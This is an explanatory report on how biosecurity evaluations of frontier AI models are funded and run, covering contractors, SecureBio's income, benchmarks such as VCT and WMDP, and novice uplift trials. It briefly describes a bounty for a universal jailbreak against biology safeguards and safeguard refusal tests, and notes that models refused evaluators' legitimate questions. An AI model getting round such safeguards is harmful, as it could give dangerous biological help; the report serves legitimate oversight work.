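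Gryphon had spent about twenty years advising governments and companies before the sale. Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* mentions Gryphon's study for the US National Institutes of Health of the risks and benefits of research on potential pandemic pathogens. Gryphon therefore had experience assessing dangerous knowledge, and AI developers now pay for the same judgement when Deloitte writes tasks or marks plans for them. Deloitte also said it would develop AI applications for health with the Gryphon team, so it earns money from helping people use AI as well as from testing it.

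Signature Science began selling AI safety services in 2023, when government agencies and developers were looking for scientists to help them. In its red teaming, specialists play attackers who want to harm people, livestock or crops. The company says they look for information that is hard to find elsewhere and check whether the model's science is correct. Accuracy matters because a confident wrong answer could waste an attacker's time. The company also sells laboratory uplift studies.

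Among the other contractors, Battelle has experience running large laboratories. Frontier Design Group has specialised, at least in its work for Anthropic, in exercises where people and a model solve a problem together. Nemesys Insights brings knowledge of security threats to the EU's consortium, which helps establish who the attacker is and what stops them now. Biologists can't answer that alone.

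RAND and SecureBio are both nonprofits, as are Battelle and the parent company of Signature Science. Nonprofits can charge for their work, but no owners can take the profits. RAND mainly publishes research and can choose its own questions, and it funded its own 2024 study of attack planning. SecureBio builds tests and runs them for clients.

Sepal AI and Mercor sell recruitment services. The Future of Life Institute names them as the source of the participants in Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial. A recruiter's choice of people can affect the scores, even though the recruiter doesn't design the test or judge the result. Participants in such a trial need some technical background without being experts, and somebody has to check that they can be trusted with an unrestricted model.

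Dyno Therapeutics, the gene therapy company that supplied two of Anthropic's design tests, doesn't fit any of these types. It has data that nobody else has. According to Anthropic, one of Dyno's tests uses 1,000 unpublished sequences of modified shells from a harmless virus. A consultancy could not easily produce a data set like that, even by hiring more biologists.

### Why there are so few of them

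Evaluators need people who understand both biology and language models, and few people do. For the manual part of its GPT-5.5 assessment, SecureBio used three of its own staff with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience. They spent a total of about 22 hours talking to the model. They still found it hard to fully establish what it knew, because it tended to refuse questions in the areas of virology that two of them specialised in.

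Writing the questions takes even rarer knowledge. SecureBio's World Class Biology benchmark has 96 questions on topics that only a handful of specialists understand, and human experts score under 15 percent on it. Anyone qualified to write such questions could probably earn more at a biotechnology company or an AI developer.

This shortage may get worse as models improve. Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, argued that once a model outperforms the best scientists, they can no longer supply the correct answers to mark it against. One way around this is to ask the model to predict the result of an experiment nobody has done and then do the experiment, and SecureBio is working on such tests. But they can't measure the value of a new idea or a scientific judgement, which may not become clear for years, and weak judgement is one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for placing its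 models below CB-2.

Evaluators also have to pay for security, because they hold questions that could be hazardous and sometimes have access to a model that will answer them. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private, marks its tests so that it can detect leaks, and takes legal advice on rules such as export controls. A new firm would have to arrange all this before it could safely take its first client. Work that draws on secret information also requires security clearances.

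Some tests also need a laboratory. For ABC-Bench, SecureBio ran one AI-written protocol on a liquid-handling robot and sequenced the resulting DNA to check that the pieces had joined correctly. A larger study, with dozens of novices, needs benches, supervisors, safety approvals and weeks of everyone's time, which rules out most organisations whose expertise is in software.

The field is small, so people move between employers. Donoughe directed SecureBio's AI group until he left for RAND in 2026, and he remains a senior adviser to SecureBio. There is less contact across borders. NTI (2026) says that many of the evaluators in China, the EU, the UK and the US have limited technical exchange with each other, and that their different methods can make findings about the same model look inconsistent.

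### SecureBio's income

SecureBio, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has two divisions, one that detects disease outbreaks and one that tests AI. Ben Mueller, the executive director, wrote in his post with Donoughe that the AI work began because frontier developers wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that the team had tripled in size during 2025.

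Developers pay SecureBio for several services, the most visible of which is assessing a model before release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group in June 2026, SecureBio ran four knowledge benchmarks and three sets of agentic tasks on the model, and its scientists questioned the model by hand. OpenAI also supplied a helpful-only version. After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards and found that the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent (SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*).

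SecureBio's policy is to ask some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and to do other assessments without accepting any money. It promises to disclose in every public report which arrangement applied, and it refuses any payment that depends on the results. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment.

SecureBio has also sold several frontier developers licences to use its tests in their own release decisions. Mueller and Donoughe describe licensing as a more durable source of support than one-off projects. In some of those projects, SecureBio gave tests to human experts for comparison or checked the quality of evaluations. In others, it supplied training data and lists of dangerous topics that developers could use to filter what a model learns. According to Mueller and Donoughe, these lists went directly into the design of several frontier models, so SecureBio has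 helped to build safeguards as well as test them.

The rest of the money comes from governments, the Frontier Model Forum and philanthropy. The forum has made several grants, including ones for research on AI agents and for operational security. Since its members include developers, some of that money may come indirectly from companies that SecureBio also works for.

The largest philanthropic supporter on record before 2026 is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a small grant for a study of how well groups of experts do on the Virology Capabilities Test. The page also lists three other grants. The largest is $4 million over three years (about $1.3 million a year) for general support, which SecureBio can spend on either division. Mueller and Donoughe also mention a multi-year grant from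 Coefficient Giving, which may be the same one.

| Who pays | What for | Amount, where known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Costs of the GPT-5.5 assessment | |
| Several developers | Licences and evaluation projects | |
| CAISI | Biological tests | $331,800 in one order |
| European Commission | Biological tests over three years | A share of one lot, split among six organisations |
| Frontier Model Forum | Research on agents, operational security and other projects | |
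| Open Philanthropy | General support | $4 million over three years |
| Open Philanthropy | Outbreak detection | $3.43 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Study of experts working as a group | $37,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Online dashboard of models' biology scores | $18,550 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Outbreak detection | $17.2 million |

Nearly all the large sums are for detection or for the organisation as a whole. The two grants specifically for AI testing total $55,550, which is not enough to pay one experienced scientist for a year.

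### What the tax filings add

American nonprofits have to file an annual return, Form 990, that divides their income into donations, charges for services and other sources. Impala's *SECUREBIO INC* reproduces the figures from SecureBio's returns for 2023 and 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations and private grants | $4,245,450 | $6,816,844 |
| Charges for services | $18,529 | $326,249 |
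| Government grants | $0 | $0 |
| Investments and other income | $55,146 | $181,236 |
| Total income | $4,319,125 | $7,324,329 |
| Total spending | $2,853,790 | $4,251,865 |

Donors provided 93 percent of SecureBio's income in 2024. Payments from developers for assessments and licences would normally count as charges for services. If SecureBio recorded them that way, all its customers together provided less than 5 percent of its income that year.

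These figures suggest that SecureBio as a whole depends little on developers' money, but its AI group may depend on it more. The figures cover both divisions, and the returns don't show the actual split. If the AI group accounted for a quarter of the $4.25 million that SecureBio spent in 2024, or about $1.06 million, and all $326,249 in charges came from AI work, the charges would have covered nearly a third of the group's costs.

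They also predate most of the business that Mueller and Donoughe describe. CAISI's October 2025 order was worth slightly more than all of SecureBio's charges for services in 2024. With that order, the EU contract and more licences, such charges probably make up a larger share of its income now. A government contract can count as a charge for services, so the zeros for government grants don't rule out future government income.

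SecureBio took in $3.1 million more than it spent in 2024. Some of that surplus may be meant for later years, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full when the funder promises it. SecureBio spent $2.03 million on outside providers and $1.37 million on salaries and benefits, so it buys in a lot of expertise itself. Intellispect, which has the same income figures for 2023, lists several contractors for software development that year, one of whom received $288,000.

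SecureBio's donors are harder to trace. Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, a profile compiled from grantmakers' tax returns, identifies about $4.6 million from eight funders in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, which funds much of Open Philanthropy's grant-making, gave $1.9 million. The Aphorism Foundation gave $1.16 million, and Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are mostly entrepreneurs, about $890,000.

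SecureBio reported about $11.1 million in donations and private grants over those two years, and the eight named funders account for around 41 percent of it. The rest may have come from individuals, who don't file public lists of their gifts, or from foundations missing from the profile. Two of the eight, Vanguard Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, manage accounts for other donors, so the money they gave may have come from those donors.

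### What each form of payment rewards

Suppose an evaluator spends $100,000 on staff and computing to assess one model. If the developer covers only those costs, the evaluator receives $100,000 and makes no profit. It has less to gain from any single job than a firm that makes a profit, though its staff still need more work when the job ends. It also can't use this money to build a new test unless both sides agree to count part of that work as a cost. Grants can pay for what the developer doesn't cover, which may be why SecureBio combines grants with payments from developers.

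A commercial fee might be $130,000, leaving $30,000 for new tests or better salaries. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* argues for charging such fees. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, not biology, generally asks for a fair market price because it thinks evaluation should grow into a proper industry. Like SecureBio, it refuses payment that depends on the outcome. It also takes only fees from the organisations it evaluates, turning down other grants and investments.

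Evaluators who are paid fees have an incentive to work quickly and reliably and to stay on good terms with clients. These qualities are useful, but a firm that wants to be hired again also has a reason to avoid displeasing its clients.

Licences work more like software sales. If a test costs $400,000 to build and five developers each pay $100,000 to use it, the evaluator makes a $100,000 profit. Adding a sixth developer costs almost nothing, so nearly all of its fee is profit. Evaluators therefore have more reason to build tests that many developers want and can run automatically than to design eight-week laboratory trials, which cost nearly as much to repeat as to run the first time.

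An evaluator can also keep selling a test after it has stopped being difficult. For Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic reused three older biology tests with only the technical changes needed to keep them running. This is useful because the old scores allow comparisons between models. But an evaluator that earns its income from licences may be slow to retire a popular test.

Under a licence, the developer can run the test without the evaluator present. SecureBio forbids companies to train their models on its tests, and it regularly compares results on its private tasks with results on its other tasks. It also keeps ABLE, its test of whether an agent can use specialised biological software, for independent assessments instead of licensing it openly, and so gives up some potential income.

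Grants can pay for work that no customer needs in time for a launch. One example is the $37,000 study of experts working as a group. A fairer human comparison would be useful to everyone who reads the scores, but no single developer had an obvious reason to pay for it. The evaluator still has to interest a funder in the project, though a grant for general support leaves it much freer to choose its own work than a grant tied to a particular study.

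When an evaluator takes no money from the developer for an assessment, a donor usually has to provide the $100,000. The evaluator avoids depending on the developer, but the donor subsidises safety tests for a company that could easily afford them. An evaluator with little spare money may also have to choose short, cheap tests or decline to test some models.

Some outside evaluators earn prizes for finding failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that worked on all five of its biology safety questions. OpenAI could also choose to give smaller awards for partial success. Participants were either vetted specialists or people accepted through an application, and a confidentiality agreement covered everything they found.

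A prize like this is a cheap way for a company to get many people to attack its safeguards. However, a capable person who tried for three weeks and found nothing would earn nothing, even though those failed attempts would be evidence that the safeguards were strong. The prize also pays only for a test of the safeguards.

### Which evaluators work for which clients

SecureBio claims the widest reach. According to Mueller, all the frontier developers and all the major government AI agencies work with its AI team. "Work with" could mean anything from a paid assessment to a joint paper, so some of them may not pay SecureBio.

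One outside tester can also be a supplier to another. OpenAI names SecureBio and CAISI as the external evaluators of GPT-5.5's biological capabilities, and SecureBio had been one of CAISI's suppliers since the previous August. CAISI may have used entirely different tests on that model.

The table lists the known links, which vary considerably in size. A dash doesn't mean there is no link, because many of these contracts are private.

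| Evaluator or supplier | AI developers | US government | EU | UK government | Philanthropy and industry bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | CAISI | Member of the FAR.AI consortium | Joint research with UK AISI | Open Philanthropy, other foundations, Frontier Model Forum |
| Deloitte, including Gryphon's earlier work | Anthropic, OpenAI | CAISI, National Institutes of Health | – | – | – |
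| Signature Science | Anthropic | CAISI | – | – | – |
| Frontier Design Group | Anthropic | CAISI | – | – | – |
| Battelle | – | CAISI, national laboratories | – | – | – |
| Nemesys Insights | – | – | Member of the FAR.AI consortium | – | – |
| RAND | Model access for its 2024 study | Research contracts, many on other subjects | – | – | Donations |
| Dyno Therapeutics | Anthropic | – | – | – | – |
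| Sepal AI and Mercor | Anthropic | – | – | – | – |

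## What do universities and grant-makers contribute?

University scientists have co-written many public tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but nonprofits and companies run most of the larger projects, often with money from foundations or an industry-backed fund. Developers and governments can also use the results, so a grant-funded benchmark may later help a company decide how to release a model.

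### University research and research with university authors

The novice trial on computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, has 19 authors. Four are from the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, and the other 15 worked at Scale AI or SecureBio. A list of affiliations can therefore make a project look more academic than it is. Knowing who employed the people in charge and who controlled the money is more informative.

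*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) is closer to ordinary university research, and the MIT Media Lab lists it among its publications. Justen ran 27 models on eight existing biology benchmarks, ten times each. The models were released between November 2022 and April 2025, and over that period the best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test more than quadrupled.

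A university can afford this kind of testing because the test questions already exist and anyone can buy access to the models. It pays its professors regardless of what they find. But a university has no more right than anyone else to access a helpful-only model.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio came up with the idea for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and built it with the Center for AI Safety. Dozens of virologists contributed to the questions. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, many traditional benchmarks test whether a model can retrieve knowledge, but success in a laboratory often depends on practical experience that is hard to find in writing. SecureBio wanted to measure whether models can give the kind of help that normally requires such experience.

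The test has 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images. Each question lists several statements about a laboratory problem, and the model has to pick out all the correct ones and no others. Guessing rarely works, since a random answer would be right 1 time in 16 with four statements and 1 time in 1,024 with ten.

Virologists scored an average of 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, and it beat 94 percent of the virologists on questions from their own fields.

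An expert score of 22.1 percent seems very low. The strict marking explains part of it, since someone who judges five of six statements correctly gets no credit. The time limit of 15 to 30 minutes per question may explain some more. The experts also worked alone, whereas people in most laboratories solve problems with colleagues.

Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000 in March 2025 to find out how a group of experts would do. The result could considerably change the comparison with o3. If three virologists each had an independent 22.1 percent chance of solving a question, and the group always recognised a correct answer, it would solve about 53 percent of the questions, more than o3 did. Real groups would probably do worse, because colleagues tend to share blind spots and don't always listen to the person who is right.

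Most of the known support for VCT came through the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum set up with money from developers and philanthropists. The Forum's June 2025 update on its biology grants, *Latest from the FMF*, doesn't give the amount. Developers therefore helped pay for a test they needed. Their own models beat the experts on it, which was awkward for any company that wanted to play down the risk.

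Many organisations use VCT, including Anthropic, xAI and SecureBio, which uses it in its work for OpenAI and the European Commission. Mueller and Donoughe describe VCT as SecureBio's flagship effort of 2025 and say it has become the leading reference point for discussions of AI and biological risk. They have an interest in saying so, but the list of users supports their claim.

Scores on VCT have continued to rise. Anthropic reported 58 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, compared with 43.8 percent for o3 about seventeen months earlier. In one assessment, SecureBio found that an unreleased model scored higher than every other model SecureBio had tested. Companies may run the test with different settings, so small gaps between their published scores mean little.

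SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard that runs every model through the same process, which should make comparisons easier. It covers more than three years of models from nine companies, includes agentic and safeguard tests as well as VCT, and combines scores into a single index of biological ability. Open Philanthropy gave $18,550 towards a dashboard of this kind, a very small sum for a tool that lets outsiders check a developer's claim that its model is only slightly better than the last one.

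### WMDP, an earlier benchmark

Before VCT, the best-known public benchmark in this field was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in March 2024. It covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety says in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it brought together the group that made the benchmark, in collaboration with Scale AI.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test cost more than $200,000 to develop. With 4,157 questions, that is at least $48 each. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The paper's authors came from many universities and from SecureBio, Scale AI and xAI. The acknowledgements list a fellowship and a training programme that supported three of them, but no funder for the whole project.

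The researchers removed 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Each of the two models they tested scored about as well on the removed questions as on the public ones. This suggests that a public test can measure dangerous knowledge reasonably well without publishing the most dangerous parts.

WMDP soon became too easy. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored around 87 percent, compared with 60 percent for human experts. WMDP mostly tests theory, so a model could do very well on it and still be little help with a failed experiment. The British government's open library of tests still includes a later version with 3,668 questions, according to Inspect Evals' *WMDP*. Researchers also use WMDP to check whether they have made a model forget dangerous material, which was one of the test's original purposes.

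### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial between June and August 2025 to test whether models that do well on benchmarks help beginners in a real laboratory. The trial is the largest published experiment of this kind.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could choose among the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using a language model before learning their group.

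For eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The scientists who checked the results did not know who had used a model.

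Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76), and two more completions in the AI group would have reversed it.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
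| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also successfully grew cells about six days earlier. Active Site split the tasks into smaller steps, and more people in the AI group completed each step, except the last step in assembling DNA.

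*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that, in a statistical model combining all five tasks, access to AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, or from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had committed to beforehand.

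The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Active Site had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent on average. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It gives some reassurance that mid-2025 models did not make an enormous difference, but it cannot rule out a smaller but still worrying one.

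Participants' own accounts help explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because it's easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. UK AISI had reported the opposite pattern in its own novice studies.

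Since the trial, developers have released several generations of models, and people have had more practice using them. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one continuous process, which made the work easier than a real attempt. The time limit and the lack of human help may have made it harder.

### Who paid for the trial and who could stop publication

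The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. None of them has said what it cost. Active Site paid participants by the hour, and they attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours across all participants. If the rate was $20 an hour, which is a guess, their wages came to roughly $450,000. Staff, materials and the laboratory would have added a good deal to that.

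In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum promised that an "independent advisory board" would review the results before publication and decide when to release them. Two of the board's ten members represented the forum and Sentinel Bio. The other eight could presumably outvote them, but the board was not fully independent, because an industry body had a seat on it.

The paper discloses both seats. Its acknowledgements also thank employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with study design and operations. Three of those companies made the models in the trial. The authors declared no competing interests. Such declarations usually concern the authors' own interests, so this one may be consistent with the acknowledgements, but someone who read only the declaration would miss how closely the industry was involved.

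A funder would have had difficulty changing the result. Active Site registered its main comparison before the trial began, and finished its analysis plan and code before the researchers and analysts knew who had used AI. Two coordinators who collected the samples did know, but they had no part in designing the study, checking the results or analysing the data. Active Site lowered the standard for one task after the trial ended, but before the researchers learned which group each person was in. It has published the analysis code.

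The board had more power over whether and when the results became public. They appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. The main finding was reassuring for developers, so nobody knows whether the board would have approved an alarming one as quickly.

### Two trials with different answers

Scale AI and SecureBio published their novice trial eight days after Active Site's. Their trial used many of the same models, but all the work was on a computer, and the effect of AI was much larger. On questions from VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without it and 22.2 percent for experts without it.

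With AI, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, a big improvement of roughly three and a half times. The researchers reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is a ratio of odds, like UK AISI's 4.7. Only 10 people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than ordinary beginners.

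The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Novices sometimes rejected good answers or failed to ask for them, which suggests that AI could help them more as they learn when to trust it. About 90 percent of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that the two trials are compatible because AI is removing the intellectual obstacles faster than the physical ones. It calls for a trial in which novices plan the work with AI and trained staff or automated laboratories carry it out, but nobody has published one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed and says the effect may depend on how much the user already knows.

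### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

The experiment that OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in 2024 led to a published pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

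Three people in the AI group finished on their first attempt, compared with one in the other group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test found the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The observations were more useful than the scores. An earlier version of the model, which could see and talk, often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how AI helps or misleads people instead of concentrating on statistical significance. They suggested running one or more large trials to find the steps where AI makes a difference, then turning those steps into benchmarks cheap enough to repeat with every new model.

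Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research programme, and OpenAI provided access to the models. The study is one of the few published laboratory trials clearly funded with public money.

### The published trials and their sponsors

By mid-2026, there were about eleven published comparisons of what people could do in biology with and without a language model. They came from nine trials, because the RAND and OpenAI trials each covered people with two levels of experience. Here "apparently" means the company ran the trial but did not say outright who paid.

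| Trial | People | Who paid | Who ran it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack planning (2024) | 45 researchers | RAND, from donations and operating income | RAND, with Gryphon | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, written tasks (2024) | 50 experts and 50 students | OpenAI, apparently | OpenAI, with Gryphon | Small gains, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, attack planning (March 2025) | Novices | Anthropic, apparently | Anthropic | Small gain, but the best plan still had critical mistakes |
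| Kevin Esvelt, predicting the effects of an unfamiliar hazard (2025) | Biologists with graduate training | Unclear | Esvelt, a scientist at MIT | Slightly worse with AI, not significant |
| Anthropic, written virology task with Opus 4.5 (2025) | PhD-level biologists | Anthropic, apparently | Anthropic | Scores about twice as high with AI |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory pilot (2025) | 10 novices | Los Alamos, with model access from OpenAI | Los Alamos | 4 of 5 finished with AI, 3 of 5 without |
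| Active Site, laboratory trial (2026) | 153 novices | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Active Site | No significant difference in the main result |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) | 57 novices | No outside funder named | Scale AI and SecureBio | Accuracy of about 17 percent with AI, 5 percent without |
| Anthropic, attack planning with Mythos Preview (2026) | 33 PhD-level biologists | Anthropic, apparently | Anthropic | Average score of 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

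The list leaves out Anthropic's acquisition trial with Opus 4, Meta's experiment with Llama 3 and UK AISI's novice studies. Companies and governments may also have run trials they never published.

The table doesn't show developers finding less danger than everyone else. Developers ran four of the nine trials, and two of those, both at Anthropic, reported large gains from AI. Of the other five, only the one by Scale AI and SecureBio did. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about half the time if it made no difference who ran a trial.

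Even a much clearer pattern would be hard to interpret, because the trials differ in many other ways. All four of the developers' trials used written work, while both laboratory trials came from other organisations. The two large gains Anthropic found involved experts and recent models, whereas RAND's teams had older models that refused to answer some of their questions. Any of these differences could explain the results, even if nobody influenced them.

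Some of the sponsors are also hard to classify. Scale AI sells services to developers and the Frontier Model Forum represents developers, but neither Scale nor Active Site makes the models used in their trials. Two teams with different funders could settle more by running the same experiment on the same models. Active Site says it wants to repeat its trial, and another group could do so using its published methods.

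### The main grant-makers

The AI Safety Fund has the most direct link to developers. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with support from the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The announcement doesn't list each funder's contribution, so readers can't calculate the developers' share.

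An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the AI Safety Fund at first, which kept some distance between the fund and the Frontier Model Forum's members. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. An industry body therefore now manages the money that researchers use to test its members' products.

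A funder influences research by choosing the subject. In its *RFP* (2024), a call for proposals on biology, the AI Safety Fund asked for technical research to evaluate risks and develop safety measures. A proposal to study whether companies should be allowed to judge their own tests would probably not have qualified. The fund has still paid for work, including VCT, that could embarrass its donors. It also paid Nemesys Insights for a benchmark of about 1,000 questions and requests on dangerous bacteria.

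The AI Safety Fund's second round of grants drew more than 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio among the winners, for a project on whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects. With a little over $10 million to cover all areas of AI safety, the fund could not pay for many trials as large as Active Site's.

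Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets much of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It does not depend on contributions from AI developers, but it has ties to the industry. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Two of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic backers have similar ties. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested. People who worried about AI early on often invested in a company that promised to build it safely. So a philanthropic grant can come from someone with a financial interest in a developer, even if the developer contributes nothing.

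Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, has an obvious reason to care about the answer to Active Site's question and does not sell AI models. The announcements about the trial do not list Sentinel Bio's own sources of money. The Packard Foundation, whose fortune comes from the computer company Hewlett-Packard, supported the trial directly and also contributed to the AI Safety Fund.

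National research councils, which pay for much of the ordinary biology done at universities, are largely missing from the funding of these tests. None is named as a funder of the nine trials, VCT or WMDP. Applying for their grants can take most of a year, during which a developer may release several models. Academic reviewers may also be uneasy about a project whose most important results might be too dangerous to publish.

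Publicly funded testers would still need developers' cooperation. Active Site needed models from three companies with the safety classifiers switched off, and no funder could have provided those without the companies' agreement.

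## How far can outsiders check what developers conclude?

Developers also control much of the evidence outsiders need to check their conclusions. When Anthropic decides that a model has not crossed the CB-2 threshold, an evaluator with access to the model can run its own tests, and a reviewer with access to Anthropic's unpublished evidence can assess whether it supports the decision. Everyone else must rely on what Anthropic chose to publish.

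Each kind of check can miss something that another would catch. An evaluator who tests the model may get a much higher score than the developer did, but won't find out that the developer left an awkward result out of its report. A reviewer who reads the developer's internal files might find the missing result, but would have no way of knowing that the developer's testers were bad at getting help out of the model.

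### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio ran its own tests on two OpenAI models in 2026 and published its own account of each. OpenAI covered the costs of the GPT-5.5 assessment. SecureBio didn't mention payment in its short summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, so readers would have to check the full technical report.

SecureBio had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than to GPT-5.5. In April, it could use GPT-5.5 for eight days with the content filters off, but the model could still refuse requests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had several pre-release versions, including a helpful-only one. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, and SecureBio chose the methods.

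| SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks | GPT-5.5, pre-release version | GPT-5.6 Sol, launch candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | About 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | About 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | Not in the summary |
| World Class Biology | 53.2% | 68% |

Both models scored above the human experts on all four benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the experts often answered only some of the questions, so their individual scores are less reliable than the models'. In one comparison on World Class Biology, SecureBio noted that GPT-5.5 led every expert except one, who had answered just two questions.

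The ranking of models also depends on how an evaluator counts refusals. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, refused more than half of the molecular biology questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. Opus 4 therefore ranks above GPT-5.5 unless the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers.

Even SecureBio's own figures for GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology don't quite match. SecureBio reported 53.2 percent for a pre-release version, but it also described GPT-5.6 Sol's 68 percent as about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59 percent. The released model may have been better than the pre-release version, or SecureBio may have used different settings.

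The helpful-only version made the biggest difference on agentic tasks. GPT-5.5 had refused so many tasks in one set that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. On one sensitive task, the safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused outright, while the helpful-only version beat every model SecureBio had tested before.

SecureBio's scientists thought GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, but they still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective. Anthropic gave poor judgement as a main reason for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It's somewhat reassuring that an outside evaluator saw the same kind of weakness, though in a different company's model.

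### What SecureBio said about the safeguards

SecureBio was more critical of the safeguards. It found GPT-5.5's refusals relatively robust but not entirely consistent. SecureBio had not systematically tried to get around them, so it couldn't say whether they would stop a highly motivated user. Because of this uncertainty and the model's strong reasoning, it concluded that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

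On SecureBio's safeguard test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refused 90 percent or more. But it rarely refused safe prompts, answering 99 percent of them.

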